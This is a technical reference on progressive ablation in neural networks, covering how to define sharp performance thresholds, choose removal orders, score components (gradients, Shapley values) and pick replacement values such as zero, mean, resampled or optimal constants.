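# Finding the Components a Model Depends On from Sharp Drops under Progressive Ablation

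## What progressive ablation is and what a threshold can show

Progressive ablation is a way of finding out which parts of a trained neural network its performance depends on. An experimenter disables the parts one after another, without restoring any, and measures performance after each step. Plotting performance against the number of parts removed gives the ablation curve. Some curves stay nearly level for a while and then fall steeply within a step or two. The network may well have relied on the parts removed at that point, but the fall may depend equally on parts removed earlier with no visible effect on performance.

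Here, a component is any part of a model that an experimenter can remove as a unit, such as a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer. Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the input, the simplest being zero.

### Lesions and pruning

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a small region of a brain to see which abilities are impaired. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) applied the procedure to a small classifier of handwritten digits, which had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Switching off one of those neurons lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while switching off another lowered it by 1.4. The word "ablation" was used in computing much earlier. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues,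 2025) traces it to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who proposed removing parts of a complex program to learn what each contributed.

Engineers arrived at the same operation because they wanted smaller networks. In *Skeletonization*, from the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network, and repeated. They also suggested, without testing it, that a large jump in the smallest remaining relevance might be a sign that removing more units would do serious damage, which is close to the idea of a threshold.

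Soon afterwards Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published what amounts to an ablation curve for individual weights. Their digit recogniser had 2,578 free parameters. To decide which to delete, they approximated the rise in training error E that follows when a set of weights goes to zero:

$$\delta E \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}u_i^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}u_iu_j$$

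Here u_i is the value of weight i before deletion, the sums run over the deleted weights, and the h terms are second derivatives of the error. Le Cun and his co-authors kept only the sum over single weights and dropped the sum over pairs, which assumes that removing many weights increases the error by the total of the increases from removing each alone. The assumption held for about 800 deletions, some 30% of the parameters. Past that point the true error rose above the prediction, partly because the neglected pair terms had grown. Much of the interest of progressive ablation lies in this region, where adding up the effects of single removals no longer works.

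Pruning and lesioning both remove parts of a network, but for opposite purposes. Someone pruning a network wants the performance curve to stay flat for as long as possible, and usually retrains along the way. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 1,500 parameters, 60% of the total, with almost no change in error. Retraining confounds a study of dependence because the curve then shows what the network can learn to do without, rather than what it had been using.

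### The parts of a transformer

Most recent experiments are on transformers, the architecture behind present-day language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. First, its attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from other tokens. Each head computes a set of weights over the tokens and adds a weighted average of information from their vectors. Then the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Each of its many neurons computes one number from the token's vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

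Because heads contribute by addition, an experimenter can fit each one with a switch. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does so with a notation that goes back to Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*:

$$A = \xi_1 c_1 + \xi_2 c_2 + \cdots + \xi_n c_n$$

A is the total that the n attention heads of one layer add to the residual stream. The term c_i is the contribution of head i, converted into the format of the stream, and ξ_i is that head's switch, either 1 or 0. Setting ξ_i to 0 deletes the head's contribution without altering any learned weight, so the experimenter can turn the head on again later. An analogous switch works for an MLP. After a deletion, every later component receives a different stream and may produce a different output, so the measured effect of an ablation combines the loss of the component with the resulting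 changes in later components.

Performance can mean accuracy on a task or, for language models in general, perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and higher values mean worse prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among ten tokens. Because of the exponential, a thousandfold rise in perplexity means the average loss rose by only 6.9.

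### Two definitions of a threshold

P(k) is the network's performance after k removals, and P(0) is the performance of the intact network. Reports that a network "collapses at a threshold" may be based on either of two different calculations.

One takes the smallest k at which the total loss, P(0) − P(k), exceeds an amount chosen by the experimenter. Call this the crossing point. The other takes the k at which the single-step fall, P(k−1) − P(k), is largest. Call this the steepest step. (Where the measure is perplexity, falls become rises and nothing else changes.)

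Any curve that declines far enough crosses a given threshold, even if it is a straight line. Michel and colleagues found both a straight decline and a plateau in a small German-to-English translation model that they tested at successive stages of training. After the first two passes through the training data, translation quality fell in a straight line as they removed more heads. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads while the model kept 85 to 90% of its score. A threshold set at a 20% loss would give a crossing point for both the barely trained network and the trained one, although only the trained one has a plateau before the drop.

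The two calculations can also disagree about whether a threshold exists. Hütten and colleagues zeroed 5, 15, 30 and 50% of the values in various parts of object detectors, models that draw boxes around things in a picture, and scored how well the boxes fitted. In one detector, damaging the attention that links its two halves lowered the score steadily, with a loss of 26 points at the 50% level. In another, zeroing just 5% of the query embeddings (learned vectors from which the search for objects starts) lowered the score by about 6 points, but zeroing 50% lowered it by only about 9. With a limit of 10 points, only the steady decline has a crossing point.

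Only the steepest step in a curve can show a sharp drop, and it must be much larger than the drops around it. A crossing point is no evidence of sharpness. The location of the steepest step is not enough either, because every curve has one, and on a straight line with a little measurement noise, the noise determines where that step occurs. In the rest of this reference, "threshold" means the number of removals at which a sharp drop occurs, and we note where a source uses a crossing point instead.

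### A toy model

Suppose a network has five components, B, C, D, E and F, and scores 90 when intact. It needs only one of B and C, because each backs up the other. Removing D, E or F lowers the score by 3 points each. Removing both B and C lowers it to 20, whichever other components remain.

An experimenter who removes components singly, restoring each before trying the next, finds that D, E and F cost 3 points and that B and C cost nothing. On that evidence B and C look like the two most dispensable parts of the network. Now remove components cumulatively in the order D, B, E, C:

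| k | Removed at this step | P(k) | Fall at this step | Cost when removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 90 | – | – |
| 1 | D | 87 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | E | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | C | 20 | 64 | 0 |

Removing each of these four components on its own causes drops that add up to 6 points, but removing all four together causes a drop of 70. The curve shows a joint dependence, meaning that the model relies on a group of components in a way that removing each one alone does not reveal. With a limit of 5 points, the crossing point would have been at k = 3, where E is removed, even though E is not part of this joint dependence.

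C is no more important than B, even though the drop comes when C is removed. If the two are swapped, so that the order is D, C, E, B, the scores are again 87, 87, 84 and 20, and the drop comes when B is removed. It always comes at whichever of the pair is removed second. At k = 4, the curve shows that removing D, B, E and C together causes the drop, and that keeping C was enough to prevent it. To find out which of the others mattered, the experimenter has to restore them one at a time. Restoring D or E leaves the score at 20, while restoring B brings it back to 84. B and C therefore form the critical set, a group whose joint removal causes the drop when removing only part of it does not.

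The order of removal also determines whether the drop appears at all. An experimenter who removes D, E, F and B and then stops sees 87, 84, 81 and 81, a gradual decline that gives no sign of a pair. If the experimenter instead starts with the components whose individual removal did the least damage, B and C go first and performance collapses at k = 2, even though removing either one alone had no measured effect.

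Philosophers of causation illustrate this with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks without one of the throws, so removing one cause at a time would make it seem that neither rock mattered. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the example to interpretability and distinguishes it from preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. B and C could fit either case, because the ablation curve would look the same whether both are always active or C stays idle until B is removed. Mueller noted that researchers had by then found preemption in language models but had not yet shown a simultaneous case. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude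 more generally that when the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, importance is not a property of the component alone.

Real networks behave somewhat like this, though less tidily. In the digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, removing a certain pair of neurons together made the network misread more than half of the sixes, all of which it had read correctly with either neuron missing alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing a group of main and backup heads together from the language model GPT-2 small did nearly twice as much damage as the sum of their separate removals. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), in contrast, removing the components that contributed most to a prediction did only about half the damage that their summed contributions implied, and the remaining components made up the rest. The sum of separate effects can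 therefore be too low or too high, which is the best reason to carry out the cumulative removal instead of calculating it.

### What to ask of a reported threshold

Three questions follow from all this. Is the drop sharp? Is it repeatable? Does it belong to these components?

How sharp a drop looks depends on how many components the experimenter removes at each step. Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT, a language model with 144 of them, in steps of 10%, least important first. Accuracy held up until 40% were gone, then dropped sharply. Each step removed about 14 heads, so the curve doesn't show whether accuracy collapsed at one head or fell steeply across a dozen. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) has the same problem with one of its two vision-language models, where it masked neurons 100 at a time and located the collapse only approximately.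 It also defines collapse by two cutoffs, a rise in perplexity of at least three orders of magnitude and a text-image match score below 22. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) plots perplexity against some 10 to 15 masked neurons, a resolution fine enough to give "sharp" a clear meaning, and finds near-normal values up to a sudden collapse. Formal tests, covered later, are needed to tell whether a drop exceeds what noise would produce.

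If a result is repeatable, changing the order of removal should leave the critical set unchanged, but there is no reason to expect k, the position of the threshold, to stay the same. When the toy model's five components are removed in random order, the drop comes at the second step in 10% of orders, at the third in 20%, at the fourth in 30% and at the fifth in 40%. In every order, the model collapses once the same two components are both gone.

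The threshold may also depend on the task. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the heads, and zeroed those with extreme scores. In a model with 3 billion parameters, performance collapsed after 200 heads with high positive scores were removed when the task was predicting string literals, and after 400 when it was predicting the ends of lines. A threshold of 200 heads therefore describes the model on a particular task, and it should be tested at least on new examples of that task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) includes such a check by choosing heads on one part of the data and measuring their effect on a held-out part.

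A network may simply fail once enough of it is missing, so a drop can be sharp and repeatable yet have little to do with which components the experimenter chose. Removing the same number of components at random tests for this. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ran such a test on mathematics problems with a reasoning model that has 1,920 heads. The intact model answered 64.1% correctly. Ablating 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they came from a group singled out beforehand (the "receiver heads") or from outside it. Ablating 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 28%, while ablating 512 control heads lowered it to 37%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but ablating the control heads also produced about 27 points of the 36-point drop, so the choice of heads can explain only about nine.

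## Choosing the order in which components are removed

A model with N components has 2ᴺ possible combinations of present and missing parts, and an ablation curve measures only N + 1 of them. For the 144 heads of BERT, that is 145 combinations out of roughly 10⁴³. The removal order determines which combinations the experimenter sees and what the result means. A threshold at k = 20 has nearly opposite meanings depending on whether the first 20 heads removed had seemed the most important or the least.

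In most experiments, the experimenter scores every component while the network is intact, sorts the components by score, and removes them from one end of the list. Alternatives include a random order, which needs no scores, and a greedy order, which needs new scores after every removal.

### Scoring the components

The most direct score is the single-ablation effect, the performance lost when one component alone is missing:

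$$\Delta_i = P(M) - P(M \setminus \{i\})$$

M is the intact model and M∖{i} is the same model without component i. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use this score with task accuracy as P. Scoring every component takes one run through the test data per component, plus one for the intact model.

Many of the effects of removing a single component are too small to rank reliably. Michel and colleagues removed 96 attention heads, one at a time, from the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) of an English-to-French translation model. Only eight removals changed the translation score significantly, and four of those improved it. The order of the other 88 may be mostly noise.

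For their own pruning experiments they used a derivative instead. With ξ_h again as the on-off switch for head h, the importance of the head is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where L(x) is the model's loss on example x and the average runs over the data. The derivative gives the rate at which the loss would change if someone began to turn the head down. Extending that slope all the way to ξ_h = 0 gives an estimate of what removing the head would do. The absolute value is inside the average, so examples where the head helps can't cancel examples where it hurts. One forward and one backward pass through the data yield the scores of all heads at once. Michel and colleagues found that removing heads in this order also preserved performance better than using the single-ablation effects. The estimate is still local, though. If the loss is flat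 near ξ_h = 1 and steep further down, I_h comes out too small.

A ranking also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) scored heads in four language models that write out their reasoning before answering. One score was the rise in loss on the tokens of the final answer. That loss was almost zero at the start because the written reasoning already contained the answer. In one model, a single head received 97% of all the measured importance, and the order of the remaining heads was close to arbitrary. Mishra then removed the 40 lowest-scoring of that model's 336 heads. Accuracy was 27.6 percentage points higher when the scores came from the reasoning tokens than when they came from the answer tokens. The gap was 32.2 points in a second model of the same size. Mishra had too few repeats on the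 two larger models to draw a conclusion.

For single neurons the problem is worse. Mishra computed their scores on two separate halves of the data and found a rank correlation of only 0.06 between the two, where 1 would mean identical orders. For groups of 100 neurons it was 0.78. An ablation curve that follows a single-neuron ranking of this kind may therefore follow an order that a second sample of data wouldn't reproduce. (A ranking by sensitivity to noise, which comes up later, is one attempt to do better.)

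### Most important first

An early drop in performance indicates a small critical set. If performance collapses at k = 5, the five removed components must contain a critical set, so that set has at most five members. This holds for any removal order, but starting with the components that seem most important is an attempt to make the upper bound as low as possible.

Bair and colleagues removed the five heads that ranked highest for mathematics from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 1,024 heads. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by about 41 points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by 1 point. Two of the five heads accounted for most of the damage, and removing more than five added little, so the curve drops steeply at the very beginning and then levels off.

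They had to set some heads aside first. Removing one particular head in the second layer of the same model lowered performance by 81 points on mathematics, but also by 38 points on the general benchmarks, and the model often just repeated itself. If that head came first in the order, the curve would collapse at k = 1 on a wide range of tasks, so the threshold, though real, would show nothing specific to mathematics.

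A late drop is harder to interpret because either the model spreads the work over many components or the ranking is poor, and the curve doesn't show which. In *Thought Anchors*, removing 256 of the reasoning model's 1,920 heads, starting with the supposedly important receiver heads, caused only a small loss. That ranking therefore doesn't put a small critical set of heads first.

The spacing of the measurements should suit the order of removal. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which covers 17 models, measures performance after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 removals and then at increasingly wide intervals, the last running from 3,200 heads to 5,120. This spacing shows an early collapse in detail, but a late one could fall anywhere in a gap of 1,920 heads.

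### Least important first

If the list is reversed, a drop instead marks the point where the model's spare capacity runs out, at least along this particular order. If performance holds through 50 removals, the model can do without those 50 components together, but a better ranking might have allowed 80. The threshold is therefore a lower bound on how many components can be removed before performance drops.

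In the classic example, Michel and colleagues pruned heads iteratively in an order set by I_h, without retraining along the way. The BERT curve described in the previous section, which held up until 40% of the heads were gone, was for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The limit rose to about 50% for judging grammaticality and 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The English-to-French model could lose only 20% of its heads before its translations became noticeably worse, and its performance then dropped sharply, as BERT's did.

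The 20% total for the translation model combines three kinds of attention that differ greatly in how much pruning they tolerate. When Michel and colleagues pruned each kind separately, translation quality collapsed once they removed more than 60% of the heads in the attention that links the model's two halves. The model still produced reasonable translations with 80% of the heads removed from either of the other two kinds. A drop in the combined curve may therefore occur because the removal order has reached the sensitive kind, rather than because too few heads remain overall.

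Mishra's more recent models have a similar curve, with a shorter plateau. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed close to its original level and then fell steeply. It reached half that level after 40 and 44 of 336 heads were removed in the two smaller models, and after 118 of 784 in both larger ones, or 12 to 15% of the heads. These counts mark the halfway point rather than the steepest drop. In the smaller models, the fall was so steep that widely spaced measurements missed it, but removing heads one at a time showed that it was spread over several heads.

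The same experiment shows how much a weak ranking can change the result, even when the model's spare capacity is the same. One model kept about half of its original 63% accuracy after 40 heads were removed in the order based on reasoning tokens. It scored 1.2% after 40 removals in an order based only on the size of each head's weights.

### Random order

With a random order, the position of the drop depends on how many critical sets the network has and how large they are. Suppose it has just one, with m members among N components. The drop comes when the last member goes, which on average happens at step

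$$\frac{m(N+1)}{m+1}$$

If an experiment removes a model's 144 heads one at a time in random order, it reaches a single indispensable head at about step 73 on average. It takes until about step 97 on average to remove both heads in a pair that back each other up, and until about step 121 to remove all of a group of five. If random orders regularly produce a collapse well before the halfway point, the network either has many critical sets or simply fails once enough of it is missing. Experimenters mostly use random orders for comparison with a ranked one, which a later section covers.

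### When a ranking goes stale

A ranking computed once describes the intact network and may not hold after the first removal. Components that back each other up, like B and C in the toy model, can rank as unimportant. If an experimenter removes the least important components first, these go early, and performance collapses while plenty of spare capacity remains. An experimenter who starts with the most important components reaches them last and may conclude that no small group is critical.

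Greedy re-ranking addresses this by scoring all the remaining components again after each removal. Once the first backup is gone, the second's score jumps from zero to the full performance drop caused by losing both, so a procedure that removes the least important head at each step will now keep it. Re-ranking helps much less when the most important head is removed first. While both backups are present, removing either one alone has no effect, so a search for the most damaging head selects neither. Finding them this way would require testing heads in pairs, and 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs.

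Greedy removal requires many model runs even without pairs. Choosing k heads from N takes about N × k runs over the whole test set. A complete curve takes N(N + 1)/2, which for BERT is 10,440 runs, compared with 144 for a single ranking. Updating gradient scores takes less computation, at one forward and backward pass per removal, although Michel and colleagues describe sorting their heads only once. Greedy removal is practical for whole layers because a model has only a few dozen of them, and this report returns to that case later.

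Bair and colleagues compared greedy selection with a single ranking on Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested a shortcut that disables a different random subset of heads in each run, then uses regression to estimate the effect of each head. The table gives the change in task score, in points, after removing the five heads each method selected.

| Task | Greedy (5,120 runs) | Single ranking (1,024 runs) | Random subsets (100–200 runs) |
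|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −55.4 | −47.9 | −48.4 |
| Writing code | −20.0 | −17.0 | −16.0 |
| Swearing | −87.5 | −59.9 | −85.4 |
| Rhyming | −59.3 | −43.4 | −34.5 |

Greedy selection did the most damage on every task. It beat a single ranking by 3 points on code and nearly 28 on swearing, so a ranking can be seriously out of date after only four removals. The shortcut appears to work well for how little computation it needs, but the table probably overstates its effect on mathematics, where it averaged 40.6 points over three repeats.

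### Averaging over every order

Another response to the problem is to stop choosing an order at all. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the fall in performance that a component causes when it is removed, averaged over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[P_\pi(k_i - 1) - P_\pi(k_i)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all N! orders π, and k_i is the step at which order π removes component i. The values of all the components add up to the total loss from removing all of them.

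Suppose a network consists of only two components, B and C, which back each other up. It scores 90 with at least one present and 20 with neither. In either order, removing the first component leaves the score unchanged and removing the second lowers it by 70. Averaged over the two orders, each component causes a drop of 35, which is its Shapley value. This is fairer than using the single-ablation effect, which is zero for both, or attributing the whole drop to the component removed second.

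Two components that work independently and contribute 35 points each have the same Shapley values as the two backups, 35 each. But their ablation curve is 90, 55, 20, while the backups' curve is 90, 90, 20. Averaging over orders divides the credit correctly but removes the jump, which was the only sign that the backups depended on each other. Averaging whole curves also hides jumps. In the five-component toy model from the previous section, the mean score over all orders declines smoothly (90, 88.2, 79.4, 64.5, 44.4, 20), although every order contains a step that lowers the score by at least 61 points.

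The lost information can be kept by splitting the value into parts. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks heads with an approximation that stops at pairs:

$$\phi_i \approx \Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\Delta_{ij}$$

Applied to ablation, Δ_ij is the cost of removing i and j together beyond the sum of their separate costs, and each member of the pair receives half of it. For the backups, the total of 35 is 0 + ½ × 70. For the independent components it is 35 + 0. Someone who looks at the pair terms before adding them up can still see the joint dependence. (The paper itself computes these terms from how widely the heads spread their attention, without removing any heads.)

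The regression on random subsets gives a related compromise. If each run disables each head independently with probability p, an ordinary linear fit assigns each backup p times the drop from losing both, because its partner is also missing in that fraction of runs. At p = 0.1, a pair whose joint removal causes a 70-point drop gets 7 points for each member. The regression of Bair and colleagues also shrinks small effects towards zero, so it could miss the pair completely. They state that their method treats such interactions as noise.

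A model with 144 heads has too many removal orders to test them all, so in practice Shapley values are estimated from a sample. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) tested these estimates on multilingual language models by removing the heads with the lowest values first. Performance rose over the first six removals. Averaged over all levels of pruning, the Shapley order beat random removal by 5.8 points but beat the gradient score of Michel and colleagues by only 0.6. Its advantage over the gradient score was concentrated in the middle of the curve and reached 12.2 points when the model was at 44% of its capacity. A simpler way of sampling the same Shapley values did worse than the gradient score at that point, so a theoretically better ranking can do worse than a cruder one if its estimates are noisy.

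### Removing "composition-oriented" heads first

All the rankings so far try to measure damage, directly or approximately. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, built an order from the activity of the heads alone and then tested whether it predicted damage. They recorded the size of each head's output at every token while a model answered ten GSM8K questions, which gave one series of numbers per head. For every pair of heads they then estimated two quantities. One was synergistic information, available only from the two series jointly. The other was redundant information, available from either series alone. In both cases they counted only information that kept the same character from one token to the next. A head's orientation score is its average synergy with all other heads minus its average redundancy with them:

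$$S_{\text{orient}}(h) = S_{\text{comp}}(h) - S_{\text{pres}}(h)$$

Zhang and colleagues call low-scoring heads preservation-oriented and high-scoring heads composition-oriented, on the theory that high-scoring heads combine information into something new. The composition-oriented heads were mostly in the interior layers.

The ablation left the outermost two layers alone and removed heads from the rest in three orders: composition-oriented first, preservation-oriented first, and random. It disabled each head by setting its part of the layer's weights to zero. An answer counted as correct only if the final number matched exactly. The main result is for Gemma 3 12B, with further curves for Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. In all five models, accuracy fell faster when composition-oriented heads were removed first than when preservation-oriented heads were, and it typically fell faster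 than under random removal.

The score involves no ablation, so this result is not circular, as it might be if the experimenters had picked heads by how much damage removing them did. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. In four models, removing the most synergistic heads first changed the output distributions more than removing heads in five random orders. Adding random noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads also caused a larger loss on competition mathematics problems than adding it to random or redundant heads.

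Neither experiment establishes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare how fast the curves fall, and a curve can fall fast without falling in one step. They also describe a performance crash of "up to 400 percent", which can't be a fall in accuracy, since accuracy can fall by at most 100 percent. Where they ran more than one random order, their random curve is an average, so it may look smoother than the curve for any single order. The targeted orders also differ from the random ones in which layers they affect, and that alone might explain part of the gap.

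*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) goes further, concluding from ablations of this kind that synergistic information collapses sharply under targeted removal while redundant information degrades gracefully. The pair of backups suggests that redundant information can also collapse sharply. If two heads carry the same information, removing the first has little effect and removing the second causes a sharp drop. If the information exists only in the combination of the two heads, removing the first causes the whole loss. A preservation-first curve could therefore stay flat for a long time and still end in a collapse.

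## What is put in a removed component's place

Most of the curves described so far come from setting the removed heads to zero. This is convenient, but it may give later components a residual stream unlike any they received in training. A different replacement value can move or eliminate the drop.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Let a(x) be a component's output on input x, and let D be the set of inputs used in the experiment. Three common replacement values are

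$$\tilde a_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad \tilde a_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[a(x')], \qquad \tilde a_{\text{resample}} = a(x') \ \text{ with } x' \sim D$$

where x′ is an input drawn independently of x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added a fourth, a constant fitted to do as little damage as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

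Here, M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

None of these four values depends on x, so each deletes whatever the component had computed about the particular input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation preserve information that is constant across the dataset, while zero ablation deletes it too. The paper's main example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which, for instance, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model should continue with "John". The correct continuation is always a name, so a component that signals that a name is due still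 does so under mean ablation, and the experiment tests only how the model picks the right one. Zero ablation removes that signal, so the experiment also tests how the model produces a name at all.

Miller and colleagues also show this in a tiny transformer whose workings are known because they compiled its weights from a hand-written program. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the model supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling that connection therefore changes nothing, but zeroing it removes information necessary for the calculation. Three automatic search methods that relied on resampling had seemed to miss part of the correct set of connections, but all three recovered the set perfectly once Miller and colleagues redefined it as the connections needed under resampling.

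A progressive run can miss a dependence in the same way. If a component only marks a text as mathematics, and the experimenter replaces its output with the average over mathematics problems, the component will look dispensable because the average still carries that mark. Averaging over general text avoids this. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) takes its means over the model's whole training distribution. It also describes how tests that swap values between matched pairs of prompts can miss components the model needs. In one of its tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping never disturbs the components that copy the name.

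### Missing information and disturbance

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later components needed. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement value itself. This value may resemble the component's output for a different input, so that later components respond as they would to that input. It may also conflict with the remaining components' outputs, creating a combination that never occurred during training.

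Each kind of replacement value can give the later layers an input they would not normally receive. If a head writes nearly the same large vector on every input, replacing it with zero takes the later layers far from their usual inputs. A mean can also be a value the component never outputs. For example, a neuron that outputs +4 on half the inputs and −4 on the other half has a mean of zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose activations have two peaks like this, neither at zero. A resampled value is always one the component could have produced, but it comes from a different text than the rest of the residual stream.

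The average size of the shift is easy to calculate. If m is the component's mean output and V is the average squared distance of its outputs from m, then the expected squared distance between the true output and its replacement is

$$\text{mean: } V \qquad\quad \text{zero: } V + \lVert m\rVert^2 \qquad\quad \text{resample: } 2V$$

When the component's mean output m is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same, and resampling shifts the stream by twice as much in squared distance. When m is large, zeroing shifts it the most. A larger shift needn't do more damage, though, because later components may ignore some directions and be very sensitive to others. For this reason, Li and Janson choose the replacement value that minimises the loss rather than the size of the shift.

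Their argument runs as follows. Take two replacement values, neither of which carries any information about x. Both delete everything the component knew about the input. If the model does worse with one than with the other, deletion can't account for the difference, because it is complete in both cases. The best measure of deletion is therefore the lowest loss that any such value can achieve. A constant is enough to achieve it, since the expected loss under a random replacement is an average over the constants it might turn out to be, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Writing Δ for the measured rise in loss,

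$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{opt}} + (\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}})$$

and the bracketed part is entirely spoofing. Some spoofing may remain in Δ_opt as well, because perhaps every possible value conveys something to the later layers.

Much of a component's apparent importance can come from the value that replaces it. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss with a fitted constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 17.7% of the loss with resampled values and 33.0% of the loss with means. So nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing came from using zero as the replacement.

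The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which leaves most of the context natural. The rank correlation with that reference was 0.59 for zeros, about 0.83 for means and for resampling, and 0.91 for the fitted constant. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that did well when the evaluation swapped in values from another input did much less well when it used zeros. An experimenter who ranks components under one replacement and removes them under another may therefore remove them in a poor order.

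### How disturbances build up

Each removal gives the later layers another unnatural value, so after k removals they receive k of them. The combined length of the resulting shifts grows roughly with the square root of k if they point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to k if they share a direction. A hundred shifts of length 1 then add up to a length between about 10 and 100.

Normalization makes the growth less even. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it divides the vector by its size, so taking something out of the stream enlarges everything left in it. Suppose the stream has length 10, most of it a constant part shared by many components, and each zeroed component takes away 2 units of that part. A signal of length 1 in another direction starts at about 0.10 of the total and rises to 0.125, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.5 over four removals. The first removal strengthens the signal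 by a quarter and the fourth doubles it, so the curve could steepen even though the components are all alike.

When a progressive run uses resampling, the removed components can all take their values from one other input, or each can take them from a different input. Values from different inputs conflict with one another as well as with the rest of the stream. Values from a single input agree, so the output may flip to that input's answer once they outweigh the remaining components. Either way, the experimenter should draw the values once and keep them, because if they change between steps, an unlucky draw can cause a drop by itself. *Conditional Co-Ablation* keeps the values fixed when it compares the effect of removing a head from the intact model with the effect of removing it after other heads have gone.

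When a group of components is removed, the fitted constants a* are guaranteed to give the lowest loss only if they are fitted jointly, so the experimenter has to refit all k constants after each removal. This is a little like healing, the short fine-tuning that some pruning experiments add, except that the remaining weights don't change.

### Activation plateaus

Disturbance can give ablation curves thresholds, rather than just making them steeper, because the drop in performance is often far from proportional to the accumulated shift. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) took residual-stream vectors from different prompts after the first layer, moved gradually from one to another, and recorded how the model's output changed. Small movements had almost no effect within what the paper calls stable regions, but equally small movements at the boundaries between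 regions could change the output a great deal. Models with random weights had no stable regions. The boundaries appeared during training and became sharper with more training and in larger models.

These flat stretches are also known as activation plateaus. In interpolation experiments on GPT-2 Large, the plateaus get flatter and the boundary between them gets sharper with every layer the shifted vector passes through. Freezing the MLP outputs eliminates the plateaus, whereas freezing the attention layer outputs makes little difference. Some pairs of prompts produce no plateaus, and the output changes at a nearly constant rate along the whole path.

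A plateau, a range of activation shifts that leaves the output unchanged, could also explain a threshold. If a model's output stays the same until its activations have shifted by 10 units, and each zeroed component adds 3 units in the same direction, performance holds for three removals (9 units) and collapses at the fourth (12 units). Any other four components that each added the same shift would have produced the same curve.

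Restoring components one at a time won't reliably expose this. In the toy model from the first section, that test singled out B and C as the critical set. Here, restoring any one of the four components brings the shift back to 9 and performance returns. All four would therefore count as a critical set, even if the model had never used any information from them. A gentler replacement value does separate the two cases. If it halves each shift to 1.5 units, the collapse moves from the fourth removal to the seventh. A pair of backups, in contrast, fails when both members are gone, whichever uninformative value stands in for them. (Joint dependence of that kind is the other main explanation of a sudden drop, and the next section takes it up.)

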